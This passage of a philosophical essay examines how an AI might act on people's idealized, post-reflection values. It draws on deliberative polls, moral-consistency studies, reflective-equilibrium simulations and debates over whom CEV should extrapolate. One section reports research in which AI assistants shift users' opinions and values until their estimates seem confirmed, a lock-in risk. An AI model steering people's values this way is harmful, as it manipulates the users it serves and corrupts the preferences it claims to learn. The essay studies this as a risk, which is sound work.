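Support crossed 50 per cent on only the first three proposals. The minimum wage lost its majority, much as conclusion B did in the valley, while the trade agreement and the skilled visas gained one, a little like conclusion C. (Support of 47 per cent doesn't imply a majority against, because people could also choose the midpoint of the scale.) Support for the other 19 proposals stayed on the same side of 50 per cent, though it sometimes changed a lot. Support for the newborns' bond, which had not had a majority before, fell by 30 points.

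An invariance filter with a high threshold, however, requires much more than a majority. At 80 per cent, only one of the 22 proposals would have passed before the weekend, the one on existing illness. Four would have passed afterwards: that one, low-skilled visas, a wider tax credit for workers and a commitment to defend NATO allies. None of the three proposals that crossed 50 per cent would have passed. So reflection need not reverse a majority to add a conclusion to the approved list, and a reversed majority may leave the list unchanged.

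Opinion also reversed more sharply within the parties than in the whole sample. Over the weekend, the share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Even for a machine built to serve one party alone, that party's majority before the weekend would have been a poor guide to its opinion afterwards on these questions.

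The control group's opinions hardly moved, so it is hard to attribute all this to the news or to answering the questions twice. The comparison matters most for participants who began at 0 or 10, because they could move only towards the middle, and some would probably have done so on a second questionnaire without deliberating. Fishkin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans who had started at opposite extremes moved closer together on all 26 of the proposals that most divided the parties. The difference from the control group was statistically significant for each proposal.

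This is strong evidence that the weekend changed opinions, but weaker evidence that better reasons changed them. By Sunday, Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party on a "feeling thermometer" had risen from about 19 to 33, and Republicans had warmed to Democrats by a similar amount. Perhaps people stopped supporting some policies because they had met pleasant opponents. Opinions on the proposals also depend on both values and factual beliefs. Someone who turns against a $15 minimum wage after learning how much local living costs differ may care about poor workers as much as before.

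Fishkin and colleagues add that when earlier deliberative polls separated information from discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is a reason to expect different procedures to lead to different conclusions. If a filter counts information without discussion as one of its procedures, a conclusion that wins support only through discussion will not pass.

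The changes in policy opinion did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) questioned both groups again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers to the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then returned to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy opinions appears to vanish, although differences in voting behaviour remained.

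Fishkin and colleagues find this unsurprising, since memories fade and people go back to their usual company and news. They argue that it does no harm to a public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. It is more of a problem for anyone trying to identify an idealized verdict. If the participants had forgotten the arguments by July, their Sunday answers were better informed. But if the group at the hotel had swayed them, their July answers may better reflect their own views.

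### Changes of mind and slips of the finger

People also change their answers without being taught anything. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants chose on the basis of eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes.

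Each session had 60 such pairs, and participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides, so participants would not recognize them. The analysis covers the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

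When participants saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. A participant who picks the same patient eight times out of ten, for example, has departed from her usual choice 20 per cent of the time. Participants were most consistent when one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced.

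Rates like these would make an invariance filter unreliable if it treated each single answer as the person's settled view. Suppose Mara has a settled view but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. If somebody asks for her verdict once after each of three procedures, all three answers will match only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), so her view would often seem to change with the procedure when it doesn't.

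Slips also shrink large majorities. If 90 people in 100 accept a conclusion and everyone slips one time in ten, about 82 will say they accept it, 81 real supporters and one of the others. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the conclusion fails and the default applies. Measurement error can therefore make the filter more conservative than it is defined to be.

Yet Keswani and colleagues think only some of the instability is error. Participants were less consistent on pairs that were hard by their own standards, and slightly less consistent if they took longer to decide. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate the weight they gave each feature. A person's models were less similar when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others, whose answers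 and models were both unstable, kept changing the weights.

Suppose one participant stops counting past drinking against a patient. She may have decided that addiction is an illness, a change of moral view that an AI should respect. Or she may be tired and have stopped reading that line. Her choices would look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else depends on why the person changed. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Since the study lasted only days and taught the participants nothing, it measures short-term fluctuation in moral judgment better than it measures moral growth.

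### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had already tried to collect something closer to reasons in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to contentious requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and helped them put the values behind their answers into words. Participants then read about a person who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers used these judgments to draw a "moral graph", in which arrows point from a value to one that participants considered wiser.

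This differs from counting how many people hold each value, because a value that few people start with can still receive many arrows. Values that came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, even though no one had named those people as experts beforehand.

However, the participants judged wisdom using the knowledge and values they had at the time. They could recognize an improvement at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, but they would probably call a verdict at a long distance foolish. The moral graph therefore records present opinion about which changes of value are improvements. That is closer to an idealized verdict than an ordinary poll is, but an ancient Greek participant might still have judged it an improvement to value a glorious death.

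### The estimation problem

An AI that acts on the judgments people would reach after reflection must estimate them, but almost all of its data are about what people think now. Its estimates can therefore reproduce present opinion, even though the target is not defined in terms of present opinion.

The Dallas figures show how a forecast can look accurate while missing every change of majority. A forecaster who assumed that deliberation would neither create nor remove a majority for any proposal would be right about 19 of the 22, or 86 per cent. His three errors would be the three proposals where reflection moved support across the majority line.

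It is hard to predict even the same person's choices a few days later. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' choices, one common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable. The least stable group's errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training. GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together, was less accurate for every group than the models of individuals. The choices of an improved version of a person must be harder to predict than the same person's choices next week.

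A quicker method might be to describe Mara to a language model and ask what she would think of the chimpanzees' cages after a year of argument. The model has learned from text in which people change their minds, so it may not just repeat her present opinion. But that text also contains many present opinions about what a thoughtful person would conclude, and the developers may have trained in some of their own, so a fluent answer could reflect those opinions instead of how people change their minds.

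The danger is greater if the model also simulates every procedure. It might predict that Mara would condemn the cages after full information, after long argument and after the removal of her biases. This would look like invariance across procedures, but all three verdicts would come from one model with one set of assumptions about where reflection leads, so they could agree because they share the same error.

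Researchers could partly test whether a model can predict people's opinions after reflection. They could give it the participants' first answers from a new deliberative poll, have it predict the second answers, and score it only on people who changed their minds. The poll would have to be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the published results. The control group would show how much of the change was noise. Success would show that the model can predict how answers change after a weekend of reflection, which is far less than a lifetime of it.

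Letting real people reflect with an AI's help would avoid some of the guesswork, but the AI might steer them. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would call the first effect a distortion and the second an improvement, though both came from interacting with an AI.

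An AI's estimate of a person's values can also become accurate because the AI changes those values. In Tomašev and colleagues' mathematical model, every person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate M of her values V. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate to (1 − λ)M + λV, where λ is its learning rate, and shifts the person's values towards its estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence.

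Suppose that M and V both start at 0, and a new experience moves the person to 1. With λ at 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.1 after one step and would need ten steps to reach 0.65 even if she stayed at 1. But with α at 0.2, the assistant's first pull moves her back to 0.8 if nothing else affects her. Her change of mind shrinks before the estimate has caught up, and her later behaviour then seems to confirm the old estimate.

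In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values. A user can therefore keep relying on an assistant even as the user's values and the assistant's estimate both diverge from those of a changing society. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants that adapt more readily would reduce this risk of lock-in. They studied simulated people, so their result shows how lock-in can happen but not how often it does. Their assistants estimate the values people hold, not idealized versions of them. But a machine that infers idealized verdicts from held values would have the same problem if it also influenced the people it was learning from.

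These studies show that opinion can change after limited reflection. Some voters who heard both sides of a question changed their views, sometimes enough to change the majority's position. None of the studies put the same people through several procedures on the same question, so it is plausible but not established that an unpopular view could win under all of them, as votes for the workers did in the valley. It is also plausible but not established that very long reflection would overturn convictions that nearly everyone now shares. The marriage polls show that such convictions can change, but a machine couldn't use them to determine which of today's would.

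## How starting attitudes can survive every procedure

Every idealization procedure starts from a person's existing attitudes, so a filter that varies the procedure but not the attitudes doesn't test the attitudes. Nobody has yet put the same people through several procedures. Even if researchers did and got the same answers every time, those answers could still come from starting attitudes that none of the procedures changed. Similarly, three clocks that agree are good evidence of the time unless somebody set all three by the same wrong clock.

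Suppose all five farmers in a valley distrust the people who live in the hills. They learned this as children, and nobody remembers why. Now they are deciding whether hill people should have the right to buy land in the valley. More information doesn't reduce their distrust, because they interpret each new fact in light of it. When a hill man returns a lost purse, they wonder what he is after. The best arguments on his side depend on what hill people say about themselves, which the farmers don't believe. Removing self-interest makes no difference either, because none of the farmers stands to gain or lose by the answer.

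All five would therefore accept "hill people should not own land here" under every procedure, so it would pass the filter at any threshold. This is worse than blocking a reform, because the AI may enforce the prejudice as an approved value.

### How far a procedure can move someone

An invented model shows when this happens. Give each person a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly she supports the hill people's right to buy land, and count anything above 0.5 as a yes. After a procedure, her score is:

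result = (1 − w) × start + w × destination

The start is her present score. The destination is the score that unlimited reflection would give her, and w is how far the procedure moves her towards it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Suppose everyone's destination is 0.9, a firm yes. The table gives results for three people under six procedures.

| w | Start 0.1 | Start 0.3 | Start 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
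| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

If the admissible procedures are the three weak ones, with w at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all three lead the person who starts at 0.1 to say no and the person who starts at 0.8 to say yes. Someone who saw only these verdicts would conclude that the two people disagreed deeply about values, although they would agree if they both kept reflecting. If the admissible procedures are the three strong ones, everyone says yes.

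A person who starts with a no changes to a yes only if w is greater than (0.5 − start) / (destination − start). For a start of 0.1 this is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which is why the first three procedures leave her opposed and the last three don't. Under all the weak procedures, anyone who starts below about 0.23 ends with a no, and anyone who starts above 0.4 ends with a yes. The procedures disagree only about people in between, such as the one who starts at 0.3. So when weak procedures agree about someone, we mainly learn that she started outside this range.

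Invariance therefore means more when the procedures can change people's views substantially. In the earlier deliberative polls that separated information from discussion, information alone changed opinions little or not at all, so a view that survives such a procedure has passed only a very weak test.

Yes-or-no verdicts also leave out useful information. The farmer who starts at 0.1 says no under all three weak procedures, but each moves her score towards yes, by 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32. A designer who recorded the scores would notice that her opposition weakens whenever she reflects, and would at least hesitate before calling it robust. The movement doesn't prove that she would ever say yes, since her score might stop rising at 0.45.

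Two features of the model make strong procedures look better than they are. First, w measures only how far a person moves, so a cult that moves people a long way also has a high w. Second, the model gives everyone the same destination. If people who start at 0.1 are instead heading for 0.2, even a procedure with a w of 0.8 leaves them at 0.18, and more reflection will never bring them to agree with the others.

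### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have long disputed whether people with different starting attitudes would reach the same views through reflective equilibrium. In this method, made famous by John Rawls, a person adjusts her moral judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. Critics have complained since the 1970s that it preserves whatever people started with. Peter Singer was one of the first, and Richard Brandt later made a similar charge.

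Both sides argued mostly from plausibility until Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A simulated person has a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. She can accept a sentence, reject it or take no position. Her principles are also sentences from the list. The model scores her overall state on three things:

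- Account: how closely what her principles imply matches what she accepts.
- Systematicity: how much follows from how few principles.
- Faithfulness: how many of her starting judgments she has kept. She loses points for denying or dropping one, but not for adding new ones.

The total score is a weighted sum, Z = α(A) × account + α(S) × systematicity + α(F) × faithfulness, where the weights add up to 1. The program picks the principles that score best with her current judgments, then the judgments that score best with those principles, and repeats until nothing changes. She is in full equilibrium if no other state scores higher and her principles imply exactly the judgments she holds.

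Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, describes a simulated person who starts with three judgments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The simple principle that you must let five die if saving them requires killing one implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness, the simulated person adopts this principle and concludes that diverting the trolley is wrong. Her starting judgments helped select the principle that changed her mind about one of them.

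Different starting judgments sometimes lead to the same principle. Beisbart and colleagues tried four sets of starting judgments about seven sentences. The first two sentences contradicted each other, and either could serve as a principle. Three of the four sets led to the first principle, even though one of them had included the second. The fourth set fitted both principles equally well, so the program chose between them at random. Two people could therefore begin with identical attitudes, reflect equally well and end up with contradictory principles.

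Freivogel then ran the model on a much larger scale, with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments. Each had seven sentences and was paired with two random sets of starting judgments, representing two people, which made 26,000 runs. A little over half of the runs (13,621) reached full equilibrium at least once, and 10,440 of those (77 per cent) had only one possible end state. In 2,444 pairs, both people had exactly one end state, and in 648 of those pairs (27 per cent) they had the same one.

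This is quite a lot of agreement for people with random opinions, but nearly three quarters of the pairs still did not end in agreement. Reflection also made people more compatible. The share of Freivogel's pairs whose judgments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7 to 31 per cent. Part of this increase came from people resolving their own contradictions, since someone who contradicts herself is incompatible with everybody. But reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

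Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. In the table, similarity is 1 if two people take the same position on every sentence and 0 if they contradict each other on all of them. The last column gives the typical number of different end states when the program tried every possible start.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same end state (%) | Average similarity, before and after | End states |
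|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34 | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27 | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31 | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24 | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15 | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

Faithfulness ties the result to the start, much as a low w does in the weighted average. Beisbart and colleagues expected more weight on faithfulness to make the method more conservative, and the last row fits this. With faithfulness weighted at 0.44, people ended up hardly more alike than they began, and only 15 per cent of pairs had the same end state. But that row also has the lowest weight on systematicity, which Freivogel thinks is the main cause of agreement because few principles are both simple and far-reaching. The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because both give systematicity a weight of 0.20. Raising faithfulness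 from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced the gain in similarity from 0.06 to 0.01, although the weight on account changed too.

If we treat the five rows as five admissible procedures, a person might reach the same verdict under all of them and count as invariant. But every procedure gives some weight to her starting judgments, so someone with different starting judgments might be just as invariant about the opposite verdict.

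We can't infer from these simulations what proportion of real people would converge, because real moral thinking involves far more than seven sentences and the simulated people never talk to each other. Freivogel suggests that discovering a drastic disagreement might make real people reconsider. A later technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested several variants of the model and found that the results depended too heavily on the set-up and weights to support general conclusions about the variants' overall performance. The simulations do show that a person can satisfy every demand of a respectable method of reflection and still reach a verdict that depends on where she started.

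### Greenie and the wish to stay the same

Many people would want the procedure to keep some of their present attitudes. If it kept none of Mara's, she might have no reason to care about its verdict. This suggests that idealization should correct a person's existing desires only where it has to.

Horne's *Too many cooks* (2022) examines this assumption using a character called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, enriching experiences and meaningful relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She could also satisfy them as a violent eco-terrorist, since she might enjoy the comradeship, find the planning intellectually stimulating and feel a great sense of purpose. If what is good for Greenie depends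 only on her own idealized desires, no outside moral rule excludes this last career. She therefore has several ideal selves, some of whom would be horrified by the others.

Preserving Greenie's desires doesn't narrow down these selves, since all of them could keep everything on her list. Perhaps an ideal self doesn't even have to keep everything. The banker might ruin her health through overwork but protect far more forest than the others, and Greenie might reasonably think this was worth it. If an ideal self can give up one desire for the sake of the rest, there are many more candidates. In Horne's account, there could be as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of desires to start from, including sets with only one desire. With six desires, Greenie could have up to 63 ideal selves.

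The obvious way to reduce the number of ideal selves is to prefer the one who has changed least. Scientists sometimes choose between equally good theories this way, keeping the one that requires the fewest changes to their existing beliefs. But it isn't clear how to measure the change. One could count the desires that survive, or consider how strong they are, how long she has had them or how much follows from them. Several ideal selves might still have changed equally little.

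Horne's deeper objection is that Greenie's present desires are just facts about her psychology. People idealize because such desires can be mistaken, so being closer to them gives an ideal self no extra authority. The closest self is also no more truly Greenie than the others, since they are all versions of her with full information and no errors of reasoning.

This looks like status-quo bias within one person. A rule that preserves as much of a person as possible would protect Greenie's love of forests, but also the farmers' distrust of hill people. That distrust is long-standing and strong, and it fits well with their other attitudes, so it scores highly on every measure of what to keep.

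Without the assumption, however, Greenie has more ideal selves, and only what they all accept passes the filter. An ideal self built from her desire for health alone might not care about forests, so even protecting the environment could fail. Nor would all her ideal selves accept that she must not blow up power stations, which is alarming because the rule is meant to be cautious.

Horne considers letting the ideal selves vote, which would probably favour the moderate careers, but prefers to let the actual Greenie choose which ideal self to trust. This is attractive as advice to one person about how to live. If a powerful AI followed this rule, present attitudes would decide the outcome, because the farmers could trust those of their ideal selves who still dislike hill people.

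### Getting used to having little

Starting attitudes can also result from mistreatment. Philosophers speak of adaptive preferences when people stop wanting what they have learned they can't have. Suppose Ines, one of the valley's seasonal workers, has never had a vote and says she doesn't want one. She thinks politics is for landowners, and she'd rather have a dry place to sleep.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that an AI which satisfies the preferences people express may satisfy ones that are "prejudiced, uninformed, or self-defeating". The paper therefore treats preferences as evidence of what an AI should do and looks for a procedure to evaluate them. One model it considers is reflective equilibrium. But reflective equilibrium begins with the judgments a person already has, and Ines's fit together very well. She expects and wants little, and she approves of the arrangement that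 gives her little. Someone who demanded a vote and also respected the landowners' authority would have more inconsistencies to resolve than Ines.

Other procedures may not do much better. Ines already knows that the farmers vote and what they vote about. She can follow an argument for equal rights and still feel that it's about other people. Removing her biases would help if her indifference counted as a bias, but a monk who has given up politics for prayer may be just as indifferent, and nobody thinks his indifference needs correcting. Unlike Ines, he gave up something he could have had, and a procedure based only on present attitudes can't account for that.

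Vivid acquaintance is more promising. Horne gives the example of someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit and so has no desire for it, but would love it after one bite. Most people who favour idealizing would accept that this person has a reason to try it. A year of voting might similarly change Ines's mind, if she found that the farmers listened to her and mended the roof. But it might take much longer than a year to undo what she learned over forty. In the weighted average, she would then have a start of 0.1, and a procedure with w at 0.4 would leave her at 0.42, so she would still say no.

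Poor people's stated preferences count. Ines may be right that a dry bed matters more than a vote, and a machine that dismissed her contentment as damage would be insulting and dangerous. But we would also want to know whether she would still be indifferent to voting if she had grown up with a vote, and no procedure that takes only her present attitudes as input is designed to answer that.

### Whose attitudes go in

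Another problem for Ines is that the extrapolation base left her out and included only the valley's five landowning farmers. The conclusion about votes for the workers passed the filter because at least four of those farmers, once idealized, approved of it under each procedure. If they had not approved, the workers' own idealized verdicts would have made no difference.

CEV's base is all living humans. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong to think that animals matter, and putting them in the base would make that error permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. In the article's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. The article also argues that people who care about animals have no right to make everyone else accept their view in advance.

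Arbital's main reply to those who want animals included in the extrapolation is that humans could still decide to include them if they were left out at first. If we ought to care about mammals, and even let their extrapolated wishes help decide the Earth's future, our extrapolated selves will see this and arrange it. If they don't, then according to Arbital "it wasn't right" to do so.

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that nobody would accept this reasoning about human beings if CEV extrapolated only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Idealized men might well decide to give women's interests equal weight, but women would have no protection if they didn't. Moret thinks animals are in the same position and face a greater risk. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, and they already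 inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for the small benefit of taste. If men had treated women as people treat factory-farmed animals, we would be even less willing to rely on men's extrapolated kindness.

Moret proposes instead to extrapolate the values of every sentient being, including any digital minds that can suffer. The procedure would add new beings as they came into existence. The AI could not include all the beings it expected to exist after its actions, because it might then create vast numbers of minds that were easy to please.

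The men-only version is a good test of Arbital's reply. Its defender can say that if women ought to be included, idealized men will include them, and if idealized men don't, then including women wasn't right. The chief executive can make the same argument. An argument that supports every possible base equally well gives no reason to prefer any of them. Arbital concedes part of this, saying that the worries about error and strange wishes would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors.

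The words "it wasn't right" also conflict with the article's own account, in which "right" refers to the speaker's extrapolated volition. If a vegan would still want animals included however long she reflected, then including them is right in her sense of the word, whatever most extrapolated people decide. Arbital's account allows the sponsors of an AI to say this about the abuse of artificial people, so it should allow the vegan to say it too. CEV is "volitional all the way down", as Kazeev and Phan put it, so it has no test of correctness until somebody has chosen whose wishes to extrapolate, and the extrapolation can't show that this choice was correct.

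The reply has some force when the procedures can move people far. If human beings would come to care about animals from almost any starting point, it doesn't much matter that only humans are in the base. But the weighted average still matters if the procedures are weak. If most people start at 0.1 on the interests of chickens, weak procedures will all lead them to leave the chickens out, and this will look like a robust conclusion.

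Arbital's remaining argument appeals to fairness and peace. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on without fighting over who rules the world. Animals and the dead can't withdraw support from an AI project that leaves them out, although the article would let a supermajority of the extrapolated living add the dead later. This reasoning makes membership depend partly on who has political influence now. A reader commenting on the article disputes even the boundary's simplicity, pointing out that some people would rather weight everyone by present influence, include everyone who has ever lived, or include future generations.

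Arbital doesn't apply the test of influence strictly. It includes small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes and because ignoring powerless living people would be a rotten thing to do. Moret replies that ignoring powerless animals is rotten for the same reason. Many of them will be present in that future too. Moret adds that people choosing the base in an earlier century would probably have left out many powerless humans and found this perfectly natural.

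I think Moret has the better argument here, but the sentient base could still be unworkable. It is hard to say what a squirrel would conclude after hearing every argument, or in what sense a creature that understood them would still be a squirrel. Moret answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so humans and animals need the same kind of help. Combining the results would also be difficult. If the filter counted a chicken the same as a person and there were three chickens for every person, nothing could reach an 80 per cent threshold without support from chickens. Moret also admits that a botched attempt could be worse than ordinary CEV, for instance if the AI created many digital minds and didn't notice that they were suffering. Moret adds that pushing for the sentient base might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. For these reasons Moret leaves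 open whether anyone should try it.

### Changing the start as well

If the filter misses shared prejudices because it varies only the procedures, the natural remedy is to vary the starting attitudes too. The designers would choose several alternative sets of starting attitudes and require at least k of the n people to accept a conclusion under every combination of set and procedure. With three procedures and four sets, a conclusion would have to pass twelve tests instead of three.

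This would catch the weighted-average case. With starts of 0.1 and 0.8, the weak procedures produce a unanimous no from one start and a unanimous yes from the other, so neither the right to buy land nor the ban on it passes. The strong procedures produce a yes from both starts, so the right passes with a much stronger justification than before. The farmers' prejudice would no longer become an approved value merely because they all shared it.

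Testing more starts means fewer conclusions pass, because each new start, like each new procedure, can remove a conclusion from the approved list but never add one. In Freivogel's simulations, the program tried all 2,186 possible starts for 30 of the random sets of arguments. These starts covered every way of accepting, rejecting or ignoring seven sentences, except ignoring them all. Reflection typically reduced them to 22 different end states. Yet in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences was accepted in at least one end state and rejected in at least one other, so a filter requiring the same result from every possible start would have approved nothing.

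So the designers would have to limit the starting attitudes, and they would need a reason for each one they left out. They could borrow attitudes from real people elsewhere. The farmers could begin with a neighbouring valley's opinions about hill people, and Ines with those of a worker who grew up voting. History could supply others, as the polls on interracial marriage do. This keeps the starting attitudes within the range that people have actually held, but it won't expose a prejudice that every known society has shared.

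Another possible test is to remove a single suspect attitude, run the procedures again and see whether it comes back. If the farmers' distrust of hill people never returns, it probably survived the first time only because it was already there. But if Mara's concern about suffering were removed in the same way, she might learn every fact about chimpanzees, hear every argument and never recover it, because that concern was part of what made the facts important to her. The test shows that an attitude doesn't follow from a person's other attitudes, which is true of inherited prejudices and may be equally true of the values she would least like to lose.

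The further the alternative starting attitudes are from a person's own, the less reason she has to accept the result as hers. Mara can recognize an informed version of herself as an adviser, but it's harder to see why she should listen to an informed version of someone with a torturer's values, or why that person's disagreement should prevent an AI from acting on her values. This is less of a problem for a population, because its members already start from different attitudes, and on many questions one person's can be used to test another's. The farmers need starting attitudes from outside the group only on questions where they all agree.

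A less drastic use of the same idea would keep the original filter but report how much each conclusion depends on starting attitudes. Researchers could take people who begin on opposite sides of a question, put both groups through the same procedures and measure how much of the gap remains. If the groups end close together, a conclusion they share deserves more trust. If each group repeats its original opinion under every procedure, the fact that the opinion never changed is no evidence that reflection supports it. This test requires people who already disagree, so for attitudes that nearly everyone shares, the designers would have only imagined starting attitudes and a machine's guesses about where they lead.

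## How the choice of admissible procedures can bring present opinion back

The farmers' distrust of hill people passed the filter because none of the procedures could change it. Present opinion can also come back through the designers' choice of procedures. If they admit even one procedure that leaves people as they are, the machine can approve only what enough people already accept.

### Two short proofs

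Adding a procedure can remove conclusions from the approved list but can never add any. A conclusion q passes the filter if at least k people accept it under every procedure in the set. If q passes after a procedure is added, at least k people accept it under each of the original procedures too, so q had already passed before the addition. By the same reasoning, removing a procedure can never shorten the list.

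Now suppose the designers admit a procedure that leaves everybody exactly as they are. Call it "no change". For every person p and every question q,

v(p, no change, q) = v(p, now, q).

Adding up these verdicts over all n people gives

N(no change, q) = N(now, q).

A conclusion q passes only if N(i, q) is at least k for every admissible procedure i. These procedures now include "no change", so N(now, q) must be at least k, which means that q must have at least k supporters today. If k is more than half of n, every conclusion that passes must be present majority opinion.

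In the valley, where a conclusion needs four of the five farmers, A (nobody should poison the river) and C (the workers should have a vote) originally passed. Once the designers admit "no change" as a procedure, A still passes because four farmers accept it today, but C fails because only one does. The other three conclusions had already failed, and adding a procedure can't make them pass.

Counting "no change" as an admissible procedure differs from majority rule because it lets present opinion block a conclusion but not establish one. Four farmers want the upstream farms to take all the water they like, but that conclusion still fails because most of them would abandon it after hearing the arguments.

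A threshold of one would let C back in, but with a threshold of half or less, the filter can approve contradictory opinions, which is a worse problem. Three farmers think it wrong to kill animals for food. Suppose the other two think it is not wrong, and nobody changes their mind under any procedure. With a threshold of two, the filter would approve both opinions. A usable filter therefore needs a threshold above half. If "no change" is also an admissible procedure, an opinion can pass only if a majority already holds it.

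### Procedures that change very little

Including a weak procedure has nearly the same effect as including "leave everyone alone", which no sensible designer would list as a way of improving people's judgment. If procedure i leads at most m more people to accept q, then N(i, q) is at most N(now, q) + m, so q can pass only if it already has at least k − m supporters. For example, if there are 1,000 people, the threshold is 800, and one procedure never adds more than 50 supporters, then nothing can pass without at least 750 supporters today.

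Designers could easily admit a procedure like this by accident. Information without discussion changed few opinions in the deliberative polls that tested it, even though giving people the facts sounds like a serious improvement. Making people's views coherent doesn't change the views of those whose views already fit together, as Ines's do. A procedure can also change opinions on one question but not on another. Learning the history of the dam persuaded three farmers to support the founding family's claim to the river, but no fact changed anyone's mind about the upstream farms' water.

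The designers can't solve this by excluding every procedure that leaves a verdict unchanged. Mara opposes torturing chimpanzees for amusement before and after every procedure, which is why her verdict seems safe to act on. We learn something from an unchanged verdict only if the procedure included a check for mistakes, just as we learn something from a proofreader's unmarked page only if she read it.

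That distinction rules out "no change", but it helps less with a procedure that tells Mara one fact and stops. The designers could admit each kind of improvement only at full strength, since a half-informed Mara is just an unfinished version of an informed one. But it's hard to say what full strength would be. If ten copies of Mara discuss the cages for a thousand years, someone can ask why not a hundred copies or a million years. Any stopping point will be somewhat arbitrary, but a thousand years of discussion is much less likely to preserve present opinion than reading a leaflet is.

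### Why improve anyone's attitudes?

The obvious case for excluding "no change" is that people idealize to remove error, and this procedure removes none. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, argues against the view that an action is wrong for you just because you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection would be pointless. Admitting "no change" to the filter has half of this effect, because the machine could never act on a truth that most people had missed, though it could still withhold approval from a popular mistake.

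David Enoch challenged the whole practice of idealizing in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarizes and answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Enoch compares a person's attitudes to a watch. We charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to repair it.

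Enoch criticizes subjectivism, the family of views on which a person's attitudes make things good for her. He asks why subjectivists would improve her attitudes first if those attitudes are what make things good for her. He thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to start from actual desires, because they want what is good for a person to engage her as she is. But getting what we actually desire is often bad for us, so subjectivists turn to improved desires, which give more plausible answers about what is good for us. Enoch thinks they have no good reason to do this unless they assume that the right answers exist independently.

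He thinks nobody could accept the results of following raw desires, and he doesn't recommend it. But if, as he argues, subjectivists have no reason to improve people's attitudes, then a subjectivist designer has no reason to make the filter exclude "no change".

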